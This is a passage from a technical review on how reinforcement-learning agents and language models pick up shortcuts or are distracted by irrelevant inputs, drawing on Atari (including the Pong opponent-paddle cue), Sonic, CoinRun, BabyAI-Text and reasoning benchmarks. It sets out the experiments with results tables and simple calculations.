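Relative positions stay the same when objects shift together, so the agent doesn't have to relearn the same response at every place on the screen. The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames, with five runs each, and read the objects from the console's memory. On HackAtari, the agent with screen positions lost 30% of its score, while the agent with relative positions lost 4%. The agent with relative positions also did better on the original games, averaging 1.10 on a human-normalised scale, compared with 0.54 for the agent with screen positions and 0.69 for a PPO agent using pixels.

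The cancellation is exact only when everything moves together. If the shields in Space Invaders move and the player doesn't, their relative positions change. Derstroff and colleagues also subtract the lowest possible score instead of the random-play score. This makes the same loss look smaller whenever random play earns more than the minimum, so their 4% isn't comparable with the losses above.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games for *JAXtari*, which lets researchers edit the rules directly. HackAtari can change only what the console's memory exposes, and it mostly switches game features off. In Kangaroo, it can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders, because their positions are not in the memory. In the rewritten version, researchers can move the ladders and also turn a bonus into a penalty.

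Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on altered versions without further training. The agents again usually did worse and rarely did better. They also learned some of the unintended strategies seen in the original games, including in Kangaroo. Both follow-ups share researchers with the 2025 study, so they extend its findings without independently confirming them.

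The rewritten games also run much faster. A PPO agent can complete 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on one graphics processor, or in under 17 minutes from object lists. This speed makes it practical to let agents keep learning in the altered game, a control the 2025 study lacked. Researchers could then compare how much agents and people improve over the same amount of experience, which is about 54,000 frames for fifteen minutes of human play.

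## Policies that follow the wrong cue in Pong and Sonic

Most HackAtari alterations show that an agent fails, but not which cue it had relied on. Pong is an exception. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents can win by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and they altered the game to check. The opponent's paddle is partly relevant, because its position affects whether a shot gets past it. But it doesn't affect where the ball will arrive, so an agent that uses it to place its own paddle is following a shortcut.

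### How the opponent's paddle reveals the ball's height

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores a point when the ball passes the other paddle. The first side to reach 21 points wins. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above the paddle and down when the ball is below it. To measure how closely the paddle's height follows the ball's, Delfosse and colleagues let a random policy play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every tenth frame. The correlation was 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

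That is accurate enough to return the ball. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall and can move over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels. A linear prediction of the ball's height from the opponent's paddle then has a typical error of

45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels.

An agent that centres its paddle on the predicted height can still hit the ball if the prediction is off by up to 8 pixels in either direction, so it would return most balls without using the ball's height. Winning points takes more precision, because only the outer 3 pixels at each end of the paddle produce a steep shot that the opponent is likely to miss. But an agent that keeps returning the ball gets many chances to hit a steep shot.

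An agent can also combine the two cues. Let b be the height of the ball and e the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose the agent moves its own paddle to

h = αb + (1 − α)e.

In the ordinary game e is almost equal to b, so every value of α between 0 and 1 produces nearly the same play and reward. The linear control problem in the first section had the same ambiguity. If the opponent's paddle stops at a height c, the agent misjudges the ball's height by (1 − α)|b − c|. When the ball arrives 80 pixels above or below the stopped paddle, a weight of only 10% on the wrong cue shifts the agent's paddle by 8 pixels, and any greater weight makes it miss. An agent can therefore lose the altered game heavily while still partly following the ball.

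### Why saliency maps did not expose the shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut using SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), the agents with readable decision trees in the HackAtari comparison. A SCoBot starts from a list of objects with properties such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position. Fixed functions calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and the researchers convert the network into a decision tree. In Pong, the tree chose its actions from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

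The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable cue than the ball because the ball flickers on screen. This explanation fits pixel agents better than SCoBots, which received object positions from the console's memory. It would apply to SCoBots only if the ball also disappeared from their object lists when it flickered.

Pixel agents have no such tree, so researchers often examine them with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the agent's action. For PPO and DQN agents playing Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays as intended. But a map shows only where the influential pixels are, not how the agent uses them. An agent with α = 0.1 in the formula above would respond to changes in both the ball and the opponent's paddle, so the map would highlight both. The map could also highlight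 the ball because the agent uses the ball's horizontal position for timing.

Saliency maps can expose other shortcuts. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame that encoded the move an expert agent would most likely make. They trained some networks to copy the expert with these hints and others with random values in the same place. In all three games tested, the maps clearly distinguished the two groups. A highlight on the hints was enough to reveal the problem because a competent player would have no reason to look at that part of the screen. The same isn't true of the opponent's paddle in Pong, which a competent player would also watch.

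### Stopping and hiding the opponent

Blüml and colleagues separate the two cues by changing the game. In one version, they keep the "lazy" opponent's paddle from the first section still whenever the ball is heading for the agent, by overwriting its height with the previous value. In a second version, the opponent plays normally but is invisible.

When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, the pixel agents and the SCoBots that had trained on ordinary Pong fell to the level of random play. The SCoBots failed even though their object lists contained the ball's correct position.

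Making the opponent lazy gives cleaner evidence about the shortcut than hiding the opponent does, because a network may respond unpredictably when an object that was present throughout training is missing.

### Removing the opponent from the object list

Since a SCoBot's inputs have names, a person can delete one and retrain the agent, which Delfosse and colleagues call pruning. With the opponent pruned, SCoBots could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. After 20 million frames of training, the pruned SCoBots averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for unpruned SCoBots and 16.4 for a PPO agent using pixels. The opponent's position is therefore unnecessary for playing well, even though some agents fail when the opponent disappears.

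Pruning an object prevents the agent from using it, but someone has to identify the object first. Pruning can also remove useful information. In Boxing, the researchers pruned the boxers' previous positions and several other properties, and the average score was 69, compared with 97 without pruning. In Seaquest, however, the score was higher with pruning, at 2,411 compared with 1,055.

The researchers also tried keeping the opponent in the list and rewarding the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball. These agents learned to play without relying on the opponent. The extra reward also made early learning easier, since a beginner agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. Like pruning, this method depends on a person knowing which cue the agent should use.

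### Pong with masks instead of a list

The masks in the HackAtari comparison come from a method called OCCAM (object-centric attention via masking). Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* by comparing four masks (object masks, binary masks, class masks and planes) with ordinary pixels and an object vector. All four masks remove the background. Object masks keep each object's appearance, while the other three replace it with a plain box. The object vector lists the properties of the objects in the last two frames.

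The researchers trained a PPO agent on each input for 40 million frames of the ordinary game, with three random seeds. They then played 10 games per seed in each version, without further training. The table gives the interquartile means, with 95% confidence intervals for the lazy opponent:

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.38 (−11 to 0) | not reported |
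| Object masks | 21 | 20 (20 to 20) | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.25 (−2 to 20) | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.25 (3 to 14) | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.44 (−1 to 20) | 21 |
| Object vector | 21 | −21 (−21 to −21) | −20.88 |

All six agents had perfect scores in the game they trained on, so those scores could not have predicted the differences between them. The agent with the most symbolic input did worst, losing every point against an opponent that stood still while the ball approached, whereas the pixel agent lost by about four points on average.

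The masks helped, but only object masks helped consistently. The intervals for binary masks and planes run from slightly below zero to 20, which suggests that some training runs produced a much stronger shortcut than others. With only three seeds, the ranking of the masks is uncertain. In a second test, the game repeated actions at random, as in the HackAtari study. Planes then scored highest against the lazy opponent (16.88), followed by object masks (12.06), binary masks (11.56), class masks (2.62), pixels (−7.06) and the vector (−19.25).

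Agents given binary masks, class masks or planes did better against a hidden opponent than a lazy one, possibly because they used both the ball and the opponent's paddle as cues. If the opponent's box disappeared, the network could still respond to the ball, but if the box stopped in the wrong place, the network would move the agent's paddle away from the ball. The vector agent may have failed both tests because its list must contain some value for a missing opponent. If that value is zero, the network may treat it as a screen position.

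### How pixel agents differed

The same paper tested pixel agents trained with other algorithms, including C51, which learns the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the average. Without repeated actions, the C51 agent scored 20.81 in ordinary Pong and 18 against the lazy opponent, nearly as much as the agent with object masks. Learning from pixels therefore doesn't always make an agent rely heavily on a shortcut.

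That result was fragile, however. The next table combines scores from the OCCAM paper with those from the HackAtari study by Blüml and colleagues, who tested agents trained for 200 million frames. In both sets, the game repeated actions a quarter of the time. The first number in each cell is the score in ordinary Pong and the second is the score against the lazy opponent:

| Pixel agent | 40 million frames | 200 million frames |
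|---|---|---|
| DQN | 16.6 → −3.9 | 19 → −15 |
| C51 | 10.8 → 1.3 | 5 → −13 |
| MDQN | 17.4 → −6.9 | 20 → −16 |
| PPO | 16.9 → −7.1 | 18 → −15 |
| i-DQN | not reported | 19 → −18 |
| IMPALA | not reported | 9 → 6 |

All four agents in both columns did worse against the lazy opponent after the longer training, although three of them improved at the ordinary game. Longer training may strengthen the shortcut, since nothing in the ordinary game penalises it. But neither paper was designed to test this, and the agents may differ in other ways.

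IMPALA lost only 3 points, although it was a weaker player to begin with. Its network, its training algorithm, or both could explain the small loss. Comparing it with the PPO agent can't show which, because the HackAtari paper is inconsistent about whether that agent used the standard network or one like IMPALA's.

### Does locality explain the difference?

Blüml and colleagues attribute the masks' success to locality. A convolutional network's filters easily detect relationships between nearby objects. The ball touches the agent's paddle at the moment that matters, while the opponent's paddle is on the other side of the screen. The researchers also draw on earlier work showing that networks tend to rely on whichever feature is easiest to extract, even if another feature predicts the answer better. On this account, masks and convolution together make the ball the easier cue.

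The object vector lists the ball's height and the opponent's height as two numbers, without any such geometry, so subtracting either one from the agent's height is equally simple. This fits the vector agent's complete failure.

The pixel agent's poor performance is harder to explain, because it also used a convolutional network. Locality therefore can't be enough by itself, so the masks must contribute something. It isn't clear what, since Pong's plain background has little to distract the agent. Giving the same masks to a network without convolutional filters would show whether locality matters, but the paper doesn't include that test. Blüml and colleagues also acknowledge that the masks' benefit is inconsistent across games, and the masks gave little protection when the cars in Freeway stopped.

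### The dispute over symbols

The OCCAM paper presents its Pong results as contradicting the SCoBots paper, which it describes as claiming that symbolic extraction is necessary to solve the problem. The SCoBots paper puts its claim somewhat differently, stressing the importance of concepts that people can inspect and change for finding and correcting such shortcuts. The two papers share two authors, Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting.

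The Pong scores show that an agent can avoid the shortcut without named objects and relations. Agents using object masks, which need only the location of each object, beat both altered opponents. In this experiment the locations came from the console's memory, so the result doesn't show how well masks work when a detector has to find the ball. Class masks and planes also need the type of each object, which makes them partly symbolic.

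The case for inspecting an agent is stronger. The spread between training runs suggests that masks made the shortcut less likely but didn't rule it out. Nobody could have told from the mask agents' scores in ordinary Pong which ones would fail. The decision tree revealed a cue nobody had suspected, and pruning removed it with certainty. The researchers could design the lazy opponent only because they knew what to test.

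The papers also disagree about which properties matter. According to the SCoBots paper, an agent needs colour in MsPacman to tell vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones. Yet agents given binary masks, which remove colour, scored 4,833 in that game, while agents given pixels scored 3,174. Agents given object masks, which preserve differences in brightness, scored 5,880, so appearance may still help. In Skiing, binary masks hide which way the skier is facing, but the agent scored −3,264, close to the pixel agent's −3,204. It may have inferred the direction from the skier's movement over four frames. Designers can therefore overestimate or underestimate what an agent needs.

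### When the mask removes the river

Riverraid shows the cost of removing too much. The player flies a jet along a river, shoots targets and must not hit the banks. OCCAM's masks treat the river as background and delete it. Blüml and colleagues tested the trained agents with new colours and then with a river that runs in a straight line at constant width:

| Input | Ordinary game | New colours | Straight river |
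|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7,849 | 392 | 6,689 |
| Object masks | 7,939 | 7,674 | 2,904 |
| Binary masks | 8,077 | 8,179 | 2,705 |
| Class masks | 8,160 | 8,164 | 2,833 |
| Planes | 7,954 | 7,995 | 2,932 |
| Object vector | 3,934 | 3,583 | 3,063 |

The mask agents matched the pixel agent in the ordinary game without seeing the banks. Blüml and colleagues explain that an agent can learn the river's layout by playing. It could, for instance, memorise where the banks are relative to the ships and other objects. That knowledge is useless when the layout changes, and the mask agents lost 63% to 67% of their scores. The pixel agent lost 15%, and nothing in the test with repeated actions. A DQN agent that learned from pixels improved from 8,987 to 13,066 on the straight river, so that layout isn't inherently harder.

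The new colours had the opposite effect, cutting the pixel agent's score by 95% while barely changing the mask agents' scores. The same mask protected the agent from an irrelevant change but left it unable to respond to a relevant one, because it hid the banks, which are part of the task state. Without them, the agent had to rely on a substitute that worked only on the training river.

However, an agent may not use relevant scenery even when it is left in the image. OCCAM's masks also delete the maze in MsPacman. In the game's second maze, the score of the agent with planes fell from 7,188 to 264, and that of the pixel agent, which could see the walls, fell from 3,174 to 168. Both had trained in a single maze, where an agent can memorise the routes and has little reason to use the walls.

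### The timer and the clouds in Sonic

Training on several levels makes memorising harder, but it doesn't prevent shortcuts. Song and colleagues found one in Sonic the Hedgehog, where the character runs through levels from left to right. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving further right, until the reward reached 5,000. They then tested the agents on 11 new levels.

Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and its timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. As with the hint pixels, the maps were informative because the timer has no bearing on when to jump. The timer is useful in training only because the game is deterministic. If a level always starts the same way and the agent always makes the same moves, each timer reading corresponds to one place in the level. The agent can then learn to jump at 12 seconds instead of when it reaches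 an obstacle.

To check this, Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000. They also covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and measured the average reward on new levels:

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard covered |
|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN (the standard Atari network) | 1,052 | 1,141 |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 |

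The gains are about 8% and 11%, and the standard deviation between runs was 40. The improvement is real but modest, perhaps because the agent could still rely on the clouds and textures, which remained visible and also move with its progress.

The scenery in Sonic makes training easier and harms the agent only when the level changes, whereas the driving videos behind the Atari games could only make learning harder.

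### More levels and what they leave unchanged

CoinRun is a platform game that generates new levels automatically, and Procgen extends this to a collection of games. In experiments on both, agents did better on new levels after training on more varied ones. This suggests that variety makes agents depend less on the details of particular levels, although a higher test score doesn't show which cue an agent stopped using.

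In 2019, Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs, most of them borrowed from image recognition, on 100 levels of CoinRun. Thirteen reached an average reward of 10 in training, and the other three reached 9. On new levels, the scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Inception-ResNet-v2 scored highest, and a network that used only attention on raw pixels scored lowest. The networks common in reinforcement learning at the time had fewer than a million parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

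There is also a theoretical reason to expect more levels to help. For m training levels, Song and colleagues cite a bound on the gap between training and test scores that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ Rad_m + O(√(log(1/δ)/m)).

The term Rad_m measures how freely the available policies can earn different rewards on different levels. If only the irrelevant features vary between levels, Rad_m is zero for policies that ignore them. Having 100 times as many levels makes the second term 10 times smaller. The formula explains the direction of the effect but doesn't predict its size. Related formulas from image recognition were too loose to predict the gaps in the researchers' own experiments.

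In a memorisation test, the researchers showed networks only the irrelevant part of the observation in a simple control problem. That part was different in every level, so a network could succeed only by memorising how to decode each one. NatureCNN, with about 600,000 parameters, memorised 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, with 622,000, memorised 2 but not 5, and a larger version with 823,000 couldn't memorise even 2. The three networks ranked in the opposite order on new CoinRun levels. The number of levels needed to prevent memorisation therefore depends on the network, and a larger network doesn't necessarily memorise more.

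Training on varied levels removes a misleading correlation only if some of those levels break it. In CoinRun, the agent's goal is to reach a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. Delfosse and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers moved the coin after training, and the agents avoided it and ran to the end. Training on thousands of different levels wouldn't have corrected this as long as the coin stayed at the end of each one.

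The same applies to Pong. New colours or backgrounds would leave the opponent's paddle level with the ball, so an agent could still rely on following the paddle. To prevent this, training would have to include opponents that behave differently. The OCCAM paper by Blüml and colleagues reports that in earlier HackAtari experiments, pixel agents did equally well when they trained directly on the altered versions, so agents can learn to track the ball from pixels once the paddle no longer indicates the ball's position.

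## Irrelevant items inside text and state vectors

Binary masks and object lists protected the Atari agents from new colours because they left colour out of the input. They don't protect an agent from irrelevant items that the designer leaves in. A list can include useless objects just as a screen can, as the Doom descriptions of over 250 words did, and the agent then has to learn to ignore them. The true-state policies in *DMC-VB* and the agent that steered the swimmer from 401 numbers did not face this problem.

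### How a useless entry does harm

Suppose a policy computes its action from k relevant numbers x and N irrelevant numbers z:

a = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ vⱼzⱼ.

The policy is invariant to the irrelevant numbers only if every weight v is zero. Training starts from random weights and uses a limited amount of play, so small weights usually remain. If the irrelevant numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and each remaining weight is 0.02, N of them typically shift the action by 0.02√N. Ten shift it by about 0.06, which may not matter, but a thousand shift it by about 0.63.

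Language models face a similar problem in a different form. They combine the words they read through attention, which gives each item a share of a total weight of 1. If the relevant item scores d points higher than each of N irrelevant ones, the standard formula gives it a share of

eᵈ / (eᵈ + N).

With d = 3, the relevant item gets 83% of the attention weight when there are 4 irrelevant items and 56% when there are 16. If the irrelevant items resemble the relevant one and d falls to 1, the relevant item gets only 40% of the weight even with 4 irrelevant items. Real models have many layers of attention, and later layers can correct errors from earlier ones, so this calculation illustrates how irrelevant items can draw weight from the relevant one but doesn't predict the models' scores.

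### Extra objects in a grid world

The closest test to the Doom experiment is in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023). The test uses BabyAI, a game in which an agent moves around an 8-by-8-tile room and follows instructions such as going to a green ball. The agent sees a 6-by-6-tile area in front of it. The original game describes this area with three grids of numbers, for the type, colour and state of whatever is on each tile. The paper's version, BabyAI-Text, instead describes each object in a sentence, for example that a yellow box is two steps left and one step forward. Both inputs come from the game's internal state, so they are supplied symbols.

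The text agent was Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, pretrained on large amounts of text. At each step, it received the goal, the possible actions, the last three descriptions and its last two actions. The researchers used the model to calculate the probability of the words in each possible action, turned these values into a policy and trained the model with PPO. They also trained the symbolic agent with PPO, but its network had about 1 million parameters and started from random weights.

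The researchers then trained agents to go to a named object in a room with 4, 8 or 16 useless objects. When the number of useless objects rose from 4 to 16, the success rate fell by 38% for the symbolic agent and by 14% for the language model. These success rates are averages over all of training, so the drops appear to include slower learning as well as worse performance at the end.

A longer input can't explain the symbolic agent's larger loss, because its three grids always hold 108 numbers, however many objects are in the room. The language model's description does get longer with every object in view, but Carta and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learned to focus on the relevant parts.

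But this advantage probably came from the model's pretraining, not from using text. In a simpler task, with a red ball and no useless objects, Carta and colleagues compared the symbolic agent with a text agent that had about as many parameters but no pretrained language model. The symbolic agent learned faster. A version of Flan-T5 that kept only its pretrained word vectors was unaffected by extra objects, but the researchers suspect this was because it hadn't learned the task at all in 400,000 steps.

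The extra objects also block the agent's path, so it has to go round them or move them, and 16 of them occupy at least a quarter of the room. Some of the loss would therefore remain even if an agent ignored every irrelevant word. Each condition had only two training runs. Random play succeeds about 30% of the time when the task is to go to an object, so the reported percentages probably understate how much learned skill the agents lost.

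The same experiments tested useless actions, which also take up space in the prompt. Agents chose from 3, 6 or 9 actions, of which only 3 helped, and the longest list included "sleep" and "think". The language model learned equally well with all three lists, while the other agents did worse as the list grew.

### Irrelevant objects in text adventures

In a text adventure, an irrelevant object can also waste the agent's turns. *TALES* (2025), a suite of text games for language models, includes ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks by typing commands. Each game contains too many irrelevant objects and containers for the agent to try them all before it runs out of steps. The best models worked out which container to visit first, while weaker ones wasted too many steps on distractors and failed. *TALES* compares models but doesn't vary the amount of clutter, so it can't show how fast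 any one model's score falls as clutter increases.

Training with irrelevant text may help a model transfer to new tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on one of four text environments (ALFWorld, a shopping site, a simulated science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle) and tested it on the other three. Adding small amounts of irrelevant content to the training observations consistently improved performance in the other environments. The researchers suggest that a richer description forces the model to pick out what matters. This resembles the benefit of varied backgrounds for pixel policies, but the experiment didn't measure resistance to the added text.

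They also had to replace Sokoban's grid with a list of coordinates for the walls, boxes, player and target, because their model made no meaningful progress with the grid. In BabyAI, the small network learned faster from grids than a similar one did from sentences. The best symbolic format therefore seems to depend on the learner, even without added clutter.

### Random numbers in state vectors

Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) isolated irrelevant entries more cleanly in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added random numbers to the lists of true measurements used to control four simulated bodies. The random numbers don't hide any measurements or affect the bodies. A list of d measurements grows to d / (1 − f) entries, rounded up where necessary, where f is the fraction of noise in the new list. They used fractions from 80% to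 99%, so the longest lists were 100 times their original length.

They trained agents with SAC and TD3, a related algorithm that trains two estimates of future reward and uses the lower one. Every agent trained for a million steps with the noise present. With 90% noise, the average returns for TD3 were:

| Body | Original inputs | Inputs with noise | Standard network | Adaptive sparse network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
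| Humanoid | 376 | 3,760 | 817 | 4,968 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 170 | 9,453 | 11,086 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 170 | 3,555 | 4,622 |
| Hopper | 11 | 110 | 2,942 | 3,330 |

Standard SAC scored about 4,500 on Humanoid without noise. If standard TD3 did about as well without noise, adding noise reduced its score by more than 80%. The state vector still contained the information TD3 needed, unchanged and free of perception errors.

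The number of useless entries seems to matter more than their share. At 90% noise, Humanoid has 3,384 of them, compared with 153 for HalfCheetah. Even at 99%, HalfCheetah has 1,683. This fits the √N calculation above and may explain why Humanoid failed at a noise level that the other bodies tolerated, though Humanoid is also harder to control.

The adaptive sparse network starts with only 20% of the possible connections between the inputs and the first layer, placed at random. Every 1,000 steps, it removes the weakest 5% and adds the same number in random places, with a starting weight of zero. Connections to useful inputs tend to grow stronger and remain, while those to noise tend to stay weak and get removed. On HalfCheetah, the average number of connections rose for the real measurements and fell for the noise. Some real measurements also lost connections, which suggests that the agent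 didn't need every measurement in the original list.

Having fewer connections is not enough. If 90% of the inputs are noise and all inputs vary equally, the first layer receives nine times as much variance from noise as from real inputs at the start of training. Removing connections at random reduces both and leaves the ratio the same. In the experiment, a network with fixed random connections did better than the standard one on Humanoid but much worse than the adaptive one. With 95% of all its connections removed, the adaptive network still scored 4,806 on Humanoid, but its HalfCheetah score fell to 8,358, below the standard network's.

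The method has clear limits. Grooten and colleagues shifted the average of the noise away from zero on HalfCheetah, with 98% noise, and trained SAC agents:

| Average value of the noise | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 6,124 | 3,744 | 419 | −35 |
| Adaptive sparse network | 9,250 | 5,642 | 5,048 | 637 |

The adaptive network scored 93% lower when the noise averaged 4 than when it averaged 0. Designers may be able to avoid this failure by subtracting each input's running average before training, which would remove a constant shift. Noise drawn from the same distributions as the real measurements also lowered scores, though the adaptive network kept its lead.

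The noise was redrawn at every step, so it resembled the random static in the Atari experiments more than the driving videos. Useless objects in a game, by contrast, usually move smoothly and look like useful ones. In another test, the researchers shuffled the order of the inputs every million steps without telling the agent. Scores dropped sharply after each shuffle, although the information was the same, and the adaptive network recovered faster than the standard one.

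### Irrelevant sentences in reasoning problems

The most detailed measurements of how irrelevant text affects language models come from reasoning problems, not games. They are relevant because a model that plays from text must also find a few useful facts in a long description. However, they don't capture the later effects of a mistake, since only in a game does a wrong move change what the player faces next.

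In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems from graphs. Each node is a quantity, such as the number of shops on a campus, and each link shows how one quantity depends on another. They fixed the chain of steps that leads to the answer, then added between 1 and 15 nodes outside it, which can't change the answer. They turned the whole graph into sentences and shuffled them. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct.

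The tests covered six models, including Grok-3-Beta, GPT-4.1 and three sizes of Llama, with 100 problems per condition. On five-step problems, increasing the number of irrelevant items from 1 to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% (a relative drop of 56%) and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2% (92%). Final answers were correct more often than complete solutions. These models are well behind the best available, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

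The researchers report that irrelevant items do more damage when a problem needs more steps. They describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of irrelevant items, and give δ for Grok-3-Beta as 0.11 with two steps and 0.49 with five. The second value doesn't fit the scores above. Starting from an error rate of 57% with one item, it would predict 57 × 15^0.49, or about 215%, with fifteen. The scores imply a δ of about 0.13, so the formula can't be relied on to predict how a model will handle more irrelevant items.

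Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) varied the number of distractors and their similarity separately in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, places a target problem among others of the same kind, and the model must answer only the target. The problems are arithmetic word problems, chains of facts about named things, and analogies governed by a hidden rule. The study used 200 problems of each kind to test three sizes of Qwen3, along with Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B.

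Adding more distractors generally lowered accuracy. Accuracy held up fairly well with moderate numbers of distractors in the arithmetic and fact-chain problems but fell faster in the analogies, where every distractor is an example of another possible rule. Making the distractors more similar to the target, without adding any, lowered accuracy in arithmetic and especially in the analogies. Similarity didn't lower accuracy in the fact-chain problems, because the names in the question identified the right chain. In a game, a description with ten identical keys could therefore cause more errors than a much longer one in which the right key has a unique name.

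Similarity to the question also had a strong effect in *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which added irrelevant material to 11 existing tests of reasoning, document search, alignment and tool use. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with a random document, 19.6% with an unrelated chat and 38.3% with text written to resemble the question. The largest average drop for any model was 80.6%, for the small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

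Those averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. With ordinary averages of the same 11 scores, Gemini-2.5-Pro drops by about 8%, 16% and 29%, and the small model by about 45%. These losses are smaller, but the three distractors stay in the same order for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The losses also vary greatly between tasks. With the similar text, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84% to 33% on one document-search test but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics.

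Giving a model tools such as a search function raised its scores on problems without irrelevant material and lowered them on problems that contained it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model relies on what its tools return and carries early mistakes into later steps. The same could happen in a game if a harness stores irrelevant observations and feeds them back to the model.

The effect of irrelevant text depends on the memory system, however. *MINTEval* (2026) inserted 1, 3 or 5 irrelevant sentences between the facts of simple stories. Accuracy generally fell as more were added. Sentences from novels, which looked nothing like the facts, did the most harm to a system that retrieves stored passages, because it retrieved them more often. For a model that read the whole story, the style of the irrelevant sentences made little difference.

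### Wording and order

Text supplied by the game can leave out colour, lighting and camera angle, but it introduces choices of wording and order that also don't affect the game.

Carta and colleagues tested changes of wording after training. When they replaced object names with nouns the agent hadn't met in the game, its success rate on a mixture of tasks fell from 0.89 to 0.87. With invented names it was 0.88 in the results table, though the main text reports a 13% drop. The agent had apparently learned to match the name in the goal to the name in the description, whatever the name was.

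Replacing the action names with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", had a much greater effect. Success fell to 0.12, about the level of random play. On the simpler task of going to an object, translating everything into French reduced success to 0.02, far below the 0.30 for random play. These changes affect the agent's output as well as its input, because the agent chooses an action by the probability of the action's words.

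The order of sentences can matter even when every word stays the same. Gupta and colleagues shuffled the statements in their problems, first within each problem and then across all the problems in the prompt. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five models:

| Problem | Original order | Shuffled within problems | Shuffled across problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 89.5% | 76.3% | 55.1% |
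| Chains of facts | 97.9% | 95.4% | 83.7% |
| Analogies | 49.7% | 29.0% | 18.5% |

A designer can prevent changes in object order by sorting the objects, such as from nearest to farthest, and prevent changes in wording by using fixed templates. Irrelevant objects are harder to deal with, because the program that generates the input has to identify which objects matter before it can leave out the rest.

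*LENS* (2026) has a language model decide which objects are irrelevant and remove them before a robot plans its movements. As the scene became more crowded, run times rose by orders of magnitude without the filter but stayed stable with it. These times exclude querying the model, which took 1.76 seconds on average. The filter also raised success rates. But in one task, the robot has to move blue objects to a target area and may need to push red ones aside. A red object is irrelevant until it blocks the way, and if the filter has deleted it, the planner can't take it into account.

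## Text and object lists extracted from images by a model

The Doom sentences, the BabyAI descriptions, and the Atari object lists and masks all came from the games' internal state. An agent that has only the screen needs a model to produce these inputs from images, and that model receives the same moving backgrounds and new colours that harm pixel policies.

### From image to action

In the notation of the first section, a detector or captioner d turns the image g(s, n) into a list or sentences, and the policy receives only d(g(s, n)). If d's output does not change with n, the policy is as well protected as one that is given symbols directly. Otherwise, the nuisance puts errors or irrelevant details into the policy's input.

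A busy background can cause the model to miss an object, report one that isn't there or mislabel one. A captioner can also describe the background, or describe the same scene in different words after a change of colour.

More errors can arise when a program turns the detections into a list. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes such a system for Atari games. To estimate speed, the program matches each object with the nearest one in the previous frame, which can fail when objects cross or overlap. The program then sorts the objects of each class by their distance from the player, drops any beyond a fixed number and enters zeros for missing ones. One false enemy near the player would push every real enemy down the list. If the detector labelled something else as the player, all the distances would change.

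### How missed objects add up

Suppose a scene has ten objects and the detector finds each one independently with probability p. It finds all ten with probability p¹⁰, which is 82% if p is 0.98 and 35% if p is 0.90. A policy that needs two complete frames to calculate speeds would have them only 67% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

Real errors are not independent. If a detector that finds each object 98% of the time missed all ten objects in the same frames, the object list would be complete in 98% of frames. If it never missed two at once, the list would be complete in 80%. For a detector that finds each object 90% of the time, these extremes are 90% and 0%. A distractor probably makes errors more closely linked, because one background can affect every object in front of it and can hide the same object for many frames.

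Some missed objects don't matter, such as an enemy too far away to affect the next move. If only two of the ten objects are relevant at a given moment, the 98% detector finds both 96% of the time and the 90% detector 81% of the time. A policy may also work when an object is missing for one frame if it has the object's previous position.

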